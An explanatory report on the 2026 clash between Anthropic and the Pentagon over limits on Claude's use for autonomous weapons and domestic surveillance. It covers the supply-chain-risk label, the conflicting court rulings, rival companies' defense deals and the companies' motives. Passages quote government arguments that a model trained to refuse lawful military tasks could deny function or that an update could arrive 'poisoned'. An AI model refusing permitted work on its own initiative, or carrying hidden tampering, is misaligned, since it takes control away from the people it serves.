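By then, Dario Amodei had been trading emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, for a month. Records before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California show that Amodei gave mainly practical reasons for the two limits. Anthropic did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake would be. It also thought that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written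 to address, and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted one.

On January 3, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the operation added to the mistrust. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes media reports, which Anthropic gave the court, that the company had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the operation. Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software working. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood. Amodei told the Pentagon in February that the company had no objection to this use of its technology, and Michael has not identified anything Anthropic did to stop it.

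Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to serve national defense, to take Claude without the limits.

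Amodei refused on February 26. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, but wrote that it could not "in good conscience" give the access demanded. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either of the disputed purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the dispute was over who had the right to rule those uses out, rather than over any planned operation.

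### The ban and the designation

In a social media post shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon that already depended on it. About an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

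That last order reached well beyond weapons or secret networks. Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's case in San Francisco, wrote in her March decision, *anthropic vs dow preliminary injunction ruling*, that a company using Claude to run its customer service chatbot could not have worked as a defense contractor. She added that the government had never before applied the supply chain risk label to an American company, and that the label was meant chiefly for foreign intelligence agencies, terrorists and other hostile actors. Government lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for the commercial ban.

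The formal justification came after the announcement. Michael completed a four-page memorandum on March 2, the next business day, and Hegseth signed the determination on March 3. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all department systems within 180 days and extended the prohibition to contractors' defense work.

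One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract soon replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried. The company predicted that the full set of measures would cut its defense-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. These were a plaintiff's forecasts, and Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court within a month. Still, even a company with growing commercial sales would have had reason to fear an order requiring its customers to choose between it and the Pentagon.

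Other parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's help. In April the company began offering its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work, and news reports that month said the NSA and NASA had started using it. On April 17, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed further cooperation.

### Claude in military operations

Official documents confirm that the military used Claude in operations but give almost no detail. In an April 8 order, three appeals judges wrote that the Pentagon had used Claude since 2024 in connection with "various military operations," as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Michael's memorandum also refers to Anthropic's questions about Claude's use in "warfighting systems" during active operations.

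The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on February 28, the day after Trump's ban. The Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was using Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. The Washington Post then reported that Claude, working inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, had suggested hundreds of targets and ranked them by importance. Both newspapers relied on unnamed people familiar with the work. Claude was still running on military networks during the phase-out period, which is consistent with both accounts, but neither establishes how closely officers checked its suggestions.

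Anthropic's two limits did not clearly forbid any of this. If Claude proposes a target and an officer decides whether to strike it, the weapon is not acting autonomously. The difference may shrink when a system proposes hundreds of targets in a short time. Anthropic can't see the military's prompts, so it had no way to tell how long officers spent on each target.

### What OpenAI, Google and others agreed to

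OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks hours after the government punished Anthropic, according to the Associated Press' *Judge* (2026). OpenAI published three red lines, which barred using its technology to conduct mass surveillance inside the United States, direct autonomous weapons, or make high-stakes automated decisions such as assigning people a social credit score. The first two closely resemble the limits over which Anthropic had just lost its government business.

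OpenAI's contract was less restrictive than this list, allowing the Pentagon to use the models for all lawful purposes. The weapons clause OpenAI published barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force but doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons. OpenAI said that if the Pentagon loosened its policy later, the limit would still apply, because the contract referred to the rules as they stood when it was signed.

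The original wording on surveillance had a similar weakness, because agencies can lawfully buy a lot of data about Americans. In early March, OpenAI and the Pentagon amended the agreement to prohibit intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses commercially purchased personal data. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement to use the service. The amendment closed an important gap, but the word "intentional" could still allow analysts to pick up information about Americans while looking for something else.

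In a memo to his staff that The Information published, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater." He was not a neutral judge, since his company competes with OpenAI. OpenAI's promised filters might block a forbidden request, which Anthropic's contractual limits could not do. But OpenAI has not shown that its filters can detect mass surveillance, which an agency could split into thousands of ordinary-looking searches.

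Google followed in late April with an agreement for classified work that, according to The Information, covers any lawful government purpose. The two sides reportedly agreed that Google's AI was not intended for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions, and must help adjust its safety filters if the government asks. Under those terms, the government could ask Google to stop its filters from blocking a use that Google had said it did not intend.

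On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put AI on its Secret and more highly classified networks. The companies were OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, the chipmaker Nvidia, the startup Reflection AI and SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI. The Pentagon said the agreements permitted lawful operational use, and it did not publish the contracts.

| | Who may limit use | Who controls the safeguards | What is banned |
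|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's position in February | Anthropic, through its usage policy | Anthropic trains the model. The Pentagon tests and runs it, and no filter can block a request | Lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans |
| OpenAI, as amended in March | The law, Pentagon policy and the contract's own terms | OpenAI, which runs filters in the cloud | Intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, and independently directing autonomous weapons where the rules require human control |
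| Google, as reported in April | The government, within the law | Google, but it must adjust filters at the government's request | No firm ban reported, only a statement of uses that the parties do not intend |
| The May agreements in general | The government, within the law | Not public | No additional bans announced |

Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon had plenty of other suppliers, and within ten weeks the Pentagon had shown this was true. OpenAI's terms also suggest that the Pentagon could accept some written limits, but it was much less willing to let a supplier set them through its own policy.

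### The case for leaving the limits to the government

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, put the Pentagon's case well in a statement from the institute. He accepted that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but argued that it can't expect to become part of military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations. Like the White House, he wanted such decisions left to people who answer to voters. Congress can also question a defense secretary or cut off funding, but citizens who think Anthropic's rules are too strict or too lax have no way to change them.

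There is also a practical argument against letting suppliers set the limits. The Pentagon buys from many companies, and its contractors combine their products. If each supplier had its own definition of "mass surveillance" or "autonomous," an officer would need to know whose model was handling each step of a task and how that company's lawyers viewed it. The problem would be worst during an attack. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. Lin read this as an offer to be flexible, which it was as a contract term, but it would be close to useless to a commander facing incoming missiles.

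A supplier can also train a model to refuse certain requests without telling customers exactly which ones, and customers might first discover a refusal during an emergency. Lawfare criticized the punishment of Anthropic but agreed that, from the government's point of view, Claude raised some concerning questions about vendor reliability.

### The case for letting a supplier refuse

Amodei told the Pentagon that the limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and where they fail, not from second-guessing how the military fights. Anthropic knows things about Claude that elected officials do not, and it can state them without claiming military authority, just as an aircraft manufacturer can say its plane will break up above a certain speed without claiming command of the air force. This argument is strong for autonomous weapons, where the danger is that Claude will get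 something wrong, but weaker for surveillance, where Claude might work all too well.

For surveillance, the better argument is about what "lawful" means. A company that believes, as Amodei does, that privacy laws have not kept up with AI can reasonably refuse to help with surveillance until they do, even if it is lawful. The Pentagon also sets some of the rules that determine what counts as "any lawful use." Limits on autonomous weapons rest largely on its own policy, so a supplier that agrees to allow any lawful use may be agreeing to whatever the Pentagon later decides to permit.

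Anthropic's two prohibitions were also not much like a veto, because the Pentagon could have read them in advance, planned around them and bought another model for anything they excluded. Former military leaders supported Anthropic in court, as did employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity, according to the list in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The employees had little commercial reason to help a rival, although they may have worried that their own companies would be next.

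The two positions on procurement were closer than the rhetoric suggested. Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could buy from another company, and Lin agreed. The principle that officials should decide how to fight justified ending the relationship, but it didn't by itself justify labeling Anthropic a security risk, which the company challenged in court.

### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. Challenges under each law go to a different court, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9. The San Francisco case challenged the designation under section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, a 2010 provision on sensitive military computer systems, as well as Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Lin suspended all three measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27.

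Lin first found that the measures were retaliation for speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Anthropic's restrictions had been in force for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a high security clearance and praised its work. The penalties came the day after Amodei publicly criticized the government's position. Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's ideology and rhetoric, and Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the company's risk level had risen. The government replied that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. But it also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that even accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have spared the company.

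She also found that the government had violated due process by giving Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand. A response mattered because Michael had misunderstood the technology. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of an operation, but Anthropic has no means of doing either. The government then argued instead that a future version might arrive "poisoned." Lin answered that this possibility created no emergency, because the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it.

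Lin decided the statutory question on the definition in Section 3252, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. She read this as aimed at covert acts, and reasoned that a supplier does not become a potential saboteur by openly and stubbornly insisting on a contract term.

The Pentagon had skipped required steps too. Hegseth had to explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his letters didn't. The risk assessment, which should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. Lin concluded that the stated reasons were probably a pretext, partly because Hegseth had threatened, days before the designation, to declare Claude essential to national defense, and Michael was still seeking a deal the day after it.

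Anthropic lost one major claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin also did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude, and the Pentagon could still end its contracts by ordinary lawful means.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon

The second case concerned section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit). In April, the judges declined to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war.

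At the hearing in May, two of the three judges focused on how unpredictable AI is. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quoted Judge Neomi Rao as calling the technology "a fundamental black box." On September 25, she and Judge Gregory Katsas ruled for the Pentagon, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

Katsas's opinion depends heavily on the verb "manipulate." The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function, among other things. The majority held that this requires no bad motive. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes what Claude will do by training each new version, and that a version trained to refuse a military task denies the Pentagon that function, even if Anthropic's reasons are good. Anthropic's lack of a remote off switch didn't help its case, because the Pentagon will need new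 versions and can't use AI that stays "trapped in amber." Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quoted Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and make operations fail.

Katsas and Rao also rejected the retaliation claim. They agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety but held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. They thought the need for speed justified notifying Anthropic after the exclusion. The Pentagon sent its supporting materials on March 19, and Hegseth considered Anthropic's response before refusing in June to reverse his decision. Since that response had failed to change the outcome, the majority saw no harm in the lack of an earlier opportunity to challenge the exclusion.

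Henderson thought "manipulate" had to be read alongside the other acts the law lists, which include "sabotage" and maliciously introducing an unwanted function. On her reading, it means deliberate, deceptive subversion and doesn't cover a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk the same label.

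Her warning is hard to dismiss, because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests and the majority's reading has no obvious limit. OpenAI's filters arguably fit the definition better than anything in Claude Gov, because they can deny a function while someone is using it. The Pentagon accepted those filters and would have little reason to call them a risk today, but a later secretary could do so under this reading.

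### Why the courts reached different results

In April, the law firm Jones Walker described the litigation as the same dispute in two courts under two statutes. The different statutes partly explain the outcome.

| | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit majority, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of title 10 (2010) | Section 4713 of title 41 (2018) |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
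| Conduct that counts | Covert sabotage or subversion | Also manipulation that denies a function, whatever the motive |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential term |
| Notice only after the decision | Unlawful, because there was no emergency | Acceptable, because the Pentagon had to move quickly |
| Result | Designation set aside, with Trump's ban and the order to contractors blocked | Designation stands |

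The appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252, so both rulings could be right on that question.

The two rulings are harder to reconcile on free speech and due process, because both courts apply the same Constitution. They may differ partly because the measures under review differed in scope. Lin considered a ban covering every federal agency and an order restricting whom private companies could do business with. A refused contract term doesn't easily explain why the arts endowment should stop using Claude, so it was more natural to infer that the government meant to punish Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit considered only Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, which follows much more directly from a failed negotiation.

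The judges also differed in how far they trusted the Pentagon's account. Lin compared its claims with its conduct and found they didn't match. Katsas and Rao gave more weight to the secretary's responsibility for judging the risks of a new technology in wartime. Lin has the stronger argument about motive, because officials recorded their irritation with Anthropic's public statements in the official risk assessment. The majority has a fair point that courts are badly placed to decide how much uncertainty an army should tolerate in its software.

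### The rehearing petition

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even where there is no sign of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The company also argues that it did not receive proper notice and that the decision conflicts with Supreme Court precedent and with Lin's ruling. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the panel for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its decision when Congress's own words showed that it had different threats in mind.

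On November 20, with the petition still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Another appeals court was also holding the government's appeal of Lin's March order while it waited for the D.C. Circuit.

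For now, civilian agencies can buy Claude, but the Pentagon can bar it from its own systems and from contractors' work on those systems. A win for Anthropic would remove the label but wouldn't restore its Pentagon business. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models and expected to move the rest by the end of the month (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

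## Racing, revenue, political favor or influence: testing the explanations

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all signed matching Pentagon agreements and made near-free offers to civilian agencies. Their reasons may have differed, and each company may have had several. The most useful evidence comes from choices that required a company to give something up, because it then had to put one goal ahead of another.

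### Five explanations

The companies most often cite the race between states. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI (2025) wrote that China's Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030 and that the American lead was narrow and shrinking. On this view, getting good models to American officials quickly helps keep the country ahead.

Critics and insiders more often talk about a race between companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left OpenAI for Anthropic and then quit the industry in September 2026, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives," according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). Dario Amodei accepts part of the charge, warning in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom that makes AI's risks worse. Neither man was talking specifically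 about Pentagon contracts.

The revenue explanation is simpler. The US government buys a great deal of software, and software companies like large customers.

Others suspect the companies want political favor. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, said in POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* that AI companies are spending huge sums on lobbying, public relations and politics because Americans are demanding regulation. Defense work could serve the same purpose, since politicians may hesitate to punish a company the military depends on.

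Finally, a company may want influence over how governments use AI. Amodei describes Anthropic's aim as a "race to the top," in which it pushes rivals to compete on safety by showing that a careful company can succeed commercially. A careful supplier could also negotiate limits on the Pentagon's use of AI that other suppliers might not request.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
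|---|---|---|
| Race between states | Companies give up Chinese business, and don't mind American rivals supplying the Pentagon | They bring up China mainly when they want something for themselves |
| Race between companies | They match rivals quickly, undercut them and try to shut them out | They share advantages with rivals, or had their plans ready before a rival moved |
| Revenue | They go where the money is, and accept a big customer's terms rather than lose it | They turn down large sums |
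| Political favor | Their requests and language suit the party in power, and they avoid public fights with it | They defy the administration at a cost |
| Influence | They offer access in return for limits or oversight, and leave if they can't get them | They drop limits and get no say in return |

### What the companies asked the White House for

In early 2025, the Trump administration invited suggestions for its national AI strategy, the AI Action Plan. The national security law site Just Security found that the submissions shared several themes, including more energy, export controls, faster adoption of AI at home, and federal rules that would override state AI laws. The submissions are useful evidence because each company had to say what it wanted and why.

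OpenAI tied nearly all its requests to China. It wanted protection from state AI laws, continued freedom to train on copyrighted material, and government guarantees to buy computing capacity, which would reassure investors in new data centers. It wrote that if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American ones could not, "the race for AI is effectively over." Meyer (2025) noted in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* that this argument served the company. OpenAI would have wanted relief from copyright claims even if China had no AI industry, so this argument is poor evidence that competition with China drove its decisions.

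Under one of OpenAI's proposals, companies would volunteer to share information with the government about their models' risks and capabilities. In return, they would get protection from liability, including from state rules on the security of frontier models, and "glide paths" to government contracts, some of them for national security. This partly supports the political favor explanation, but OpenAI wanted both the contracts and the lighter rules as rewards for cooperating on safety, and was not offering defense work in exchange for lighter rules.

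OpenAI also came close to asking for rules that would favor companies like itself. It complained that a federal security approval took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three for the commercial equivalent, and suggested a faster route for companies that met certain criteria. One possible criterion was having built a model that ranked in the top 20 on a recognized test, which would exclude a startup with a good product built on another company's model. OpenAI also urged agencies to buy from frontier laboratories and "not just their legacy IT providers." These proposals fit a company trying to win business, but they were aimed at older contractors and resellers rather than at Anthropic and Google, which could have met the criterion as easily as OpenAI.

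Google wanted many of the same things but talked less about rivalry. Maginative's *Google Pushes for Pro-Innovation AI Policy* contrasted Google's emphasis on economic growth with OpenAI's picture of AI as a geopolitical contest. Google asked for a single national approach to frontier AI instead of "a chaotic patchwork" of state rules, and for export controls that would still let American companies sell AI services abroad. It also suggested that agencies use compatible products from several suppliers, which would help any company trying to sell to an agency whose staff already used Microsoft's software.

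Some of Anthropic's (2025) requests are harder to explain by self-interest. It asked the White House to keep the AI Safety Institute, the government's model-testing body, and to build up classified facilities for testing powerful models. It wrote that if the evidence showed critical risks to national security, the government should require developers like Anthropic to test for them. It also volunteered that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become worryingly better at helping with parts of biological weapons development.

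But Anthropic also proposed policies that would be very good for sales. It asked the government to find every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and to add AI where appropriate. It also wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to use their full legal powers to speed up AI research, development and procurement. Either a belief in the race between states or a wish to sell its product could explain these requests.

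### Chips and Chinese customers

Anthropic gave up revenue in September 2025 when it barred companies more than 50 percent owned by firms based in China or other countries it doesn't serve. It had already refused to serve China, but Chinese companies were gaining access through subsidiaries elsewhere. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that an executive told the Financial Times the change would cost "the low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue. That is at least 50 times the $2 million that the Pentagon had committed to Anthropic in July.

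The decision is strong evidence against revenue as the only motive, at least in the short run. It also supports the race between states as an explanation more than any speech does, because it cost the company money. However, the figure is Anthropic's own estimate, and a company that wants credit for a sacrifice has no reason to understate it.

The stated reasons were also partly commercial. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) warned that Chinese law could force such customers to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It added that they might use Claude to improve their own models through distillation (training one model on another's answers) and then compete with American companies. Anthropic would have reason to stop that even if it didn't care about the balance of power. A public stand against China was also likely to win favor in Washington.

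The companies' views on chip exports help separate these motives. OpenAI wanted to keep advanced chips from China while lifting the caps on how much computing power friendly countries could buy. Using a sales term, it called those countries the "serviceable" part of the world market. Anthropic wanted tighter rules. It asked the government to restrict the H20, which Nvidia had designed for sale to China, and to consider lowering the number of advanced chips some other countries could buy without a review.

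Tighter export controls cost Anthropic nothing directly, because it doesn't sell chips, and they hold back its Chinese competitors. The political downside was larger. Nvidia lobbied hard for the opposite policy, and President Trump eased the restrictions on its sales to China in July 2025 and lifted them that December, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Anthropic praised the infrastructure and adoption sections of the finished Action Plan in its response, but wrote that strict export controls were still a crucial next step. A company that put political favor first would probably have dropped the subject.

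Amodei was still making this argument in September 2026, in an essay that called for slower progress in AI. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines that make them. China's commerce ministry criticized the essay, and its reaction illustrates a difficulty with the plan. A government is unlikely to see a slowdown as neutral if the plan also keeps its country behind.

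### Small contracts, low prices and a costly refusal

The pursuit of revenue can explain both the small Pentagon agreements and the near-free offers to civilian agencies, because a patient company would accept little money at first in the hope of larger sales later.

Such a company would not have kept its two limits despite the threat to its business, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) reported that investors had put more than $60 billion into Anthropic, half of it in the month before.

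Anthropic may also have had a commercial reason to refuse. It presents itself to customers and potential recruits as the careful AI company. Dropping its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons under threat would have damaged that reputation, perhaps by more than the Pentagon's business was worth. But this explanation is more convincing in hindsight, because on February 26 Anthropic could not know that a judge would suspend most of the penalties within a month. The simplest explanation is that its leaders meant what they said about the limits, and that the company's reputation made the decision somewhat easier.

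The refusal also counts against the explanation that companies were racing each other, at least for Anthropic. Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which a company determined to beat OpenAI would have been unlikely to do. The offer makes more sense if Anthropic cared mainly about American strength, since a rival's model would also serve the Pentagon.

OpenAI's conduct that week fits the race between companies much better. It reached an agreement hours after the government punished Anthropic, and that timing gave it a large opportunity to gain from a competitor's loss. A wish for influence may also have played a part, since OpenAI had already been talking to the Pentagon and did secure written limits.

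Elsewhere, the evidence of a race between companies is weaker than it first appears. CDAO wanted several suppliers from the start, so a rush to catch up does not fully explain the July awards. The companies seem to have undercut one another on price for civilian agencies, but OpenAI and Anthropic later gave up their near-zero prices while Google kept its own. If those two had been desperate to keep every government customer, they would have held their prices down for as long as Google did.

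### Lobbying and political protection

OpenAI and Anthropic both spent much more on federal lobbying as their government business grew. The 2025 figures come from Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* (2026). The 2026 figures come from two Axios articles, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) and *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Anthropic's 2024 figure is calculated from its reported spending growth of more than 330 percent in 2025.

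| | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1.76 million | Nearly $3 million | About $2.2 million |
| Anthropic | About $0.7 million | $3.1 million | More than $3.5 million |

Anthropic therefore spent more on lobbying in 2025 than the Pentagon committed to it at signing. Such lobbying sums are still modest for the industry. Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 alone (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

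The lobbying totals are weak evidence of why the companies took up defense work, because they don't show how much went to each subject. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's lobbyists worked on Pentagon procurement, export controls, cybersecurity, safety standards and health care. OpenAI's subjects included copyright, cloud computing and privacy. A company would also lobby more if it wanted stricter rules, and POGO noted that some AI companies favor more oversight.

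If the companies hoped that serving the military would protect them from the government, it largely failed to. Anthropic had built a model for classified work, and the government still tried to cut the company off. In June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, and the company took them offline. Fortune (2026) counted this as the government's second blacklisting of Anthropic that year. Axios reported that the government also delayed the release of OpenAI's latest model, although OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful purposes" language.

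Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon doesn't rule out that the company had sought political favor. After an earlier public clash with David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, Amodei published a post stressing how much Anthropic had cooperated with the administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. He evidently thought cooperation would help secure the good relations he wanted. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reported that by October 2026 the company was warning investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits ended.

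Timing also limits how much political favor can explain. The companies made their first moves under Joe Biden, so those moves can't have been attempts to court President Trump, though the companies may still have wanted to be on good terms with whoever was in office. Political favor fits 2025 better, when Google dropped its weapons pledge and company leaders credited Trump in their discount announcements.

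### Safety work with the government

Anthropic began working with nuclear officials before it sold to intelligence agencies. In April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing whether people could get dangerous nuclear information from Claude. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) described the project as a step toward similar partnerships with other agencies.

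The testing led to a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and worrying ones. They built it in stages:

1. NNSA experts spent a year testing Claude, and drew up a list of signs that someone might be trying to develop a weapon.
2. Anthropic used the list to train a classifier, and tested it on more than 300 artificial prompts. It used artificial ones to protect its customers' privacy.
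3. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had judged the test prompts correctly, and helped to refine it.
4. Anthropic began running the classifier on real conversations with Claude.

In tests, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the nuclear weapons queries and flagged no harmless ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put its overall accuracy at 96 percent. These are good results, but a test of a few hundred prompts can't rule out a false alarm rate of, say, half a percent, which would produce many false alarms among millions of real conversations about nuclear power or history homework.

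Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. This is some evidence against the racing explanation, because a company seeking an edge over its rivals would have kept the method to itself. But secrecy would have given Anthropic little advantage, since customers are unlikely to choose a chatbot for its ability to detect people trying to build nuclear weapons. Anthropic also had a reason to share the method, because an accident with any company's model would hurt the whole industry.

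The classifier is weaker evidence for influence over how governments use AI, because it governs what members of the public can get from Claude. Government experts shaped a company's product, but the company gained no say over what the NNSA or the Pentagon did with AI. The same is true of the testing that Anthropic arranged with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the two bodies' access to its systems at several stages of development. This access is useful for safety and makes officials familiar with the company's models, but it does not limit what military commanders can do with AI.

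Safety work and sales can also support each other without anybody acting in bad faith. An agency that has tested a model for months knows its weaknesses and trusts its maker more. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that in August 2026 companies were working with the White House on secret safety measures and offering ideas to keep federal contracts coming. An observer could not easily tell which purpose mattered more, and the participants might have disagreed.

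The best evidence for influence is still the contract limits that Anthropic kept and OpenAI obtained. But a company also needs to know what its customer is doing to have influence, and Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. Google reportedly promised to adjust its safety filters on request, which is close to the opposite of influence.

### Building more capable models, or adopting existing ones

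Defense work could have helped companies build more capable AI faster by bringing in money, data or computing power, or by winning looser rules for developers. The public evidence differs for each.

Money made almost no difference. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.956 billion. At that rate, it earned $200 million, the ceiling of its Pentagon agreement, in about 26 hours. It had also committed to $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, more than 4,000 times the ceiling. Anthropic grew to this size in a year when the Pentagon was pushing it out. If defense contracts had been paying for its research, losing them should have slowed its growth.

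Data is a more likely route, since the Pentagon could share its test datasets and Anduril planned to use its drone data to train OpenAI's models. In its Action Plan submission, OpenAI also asked the government to pay for custom models trained on classified data, for tasks such as classified nuclear work or interpreting satellite images. Such data would make a model better at those tasks. It might also help a little with general ability, but nobody has published evidence that it did. Secrecy rules would also make classified data hard to use in a commercial model.

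The companies wanted much more computing power from the government than they are known to have received through defense work. OpenAI asked agencies to fund and secure the hardware for custom national security models. The one clear example of shared hardware is Venado, the Los Alamos supercomputer, where government scientists have adopted an existing OpenAI model.

Looser rules could have had the largest effect, but no public record shows officials granting relief because a company was supplying the military. Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 that aimed to limit state AI laws, as OpenAI and Google had wanted. The Action Plan supported faster permits for data centers and power lines, as Anthropic had wanted. Both could help companies train larger models sooner. Yet the administration was already inclined to do these things. In March 2025, before any of the four companies had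 signed its $200 million agreement, Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) noted that officials had made beating China a major priority and were dismantling or reshaping Biden's safety policies.

The evidence that defense work sped up adoption is much stronger. More than a million people have tried the Pentagon's AI portal, and the companies changed their models, prices and contract terms to suit government buyers. Some of this work may even have slightly slowed the development of new models, since engineers adapting Claude to a classified network have less time to work on its next version.

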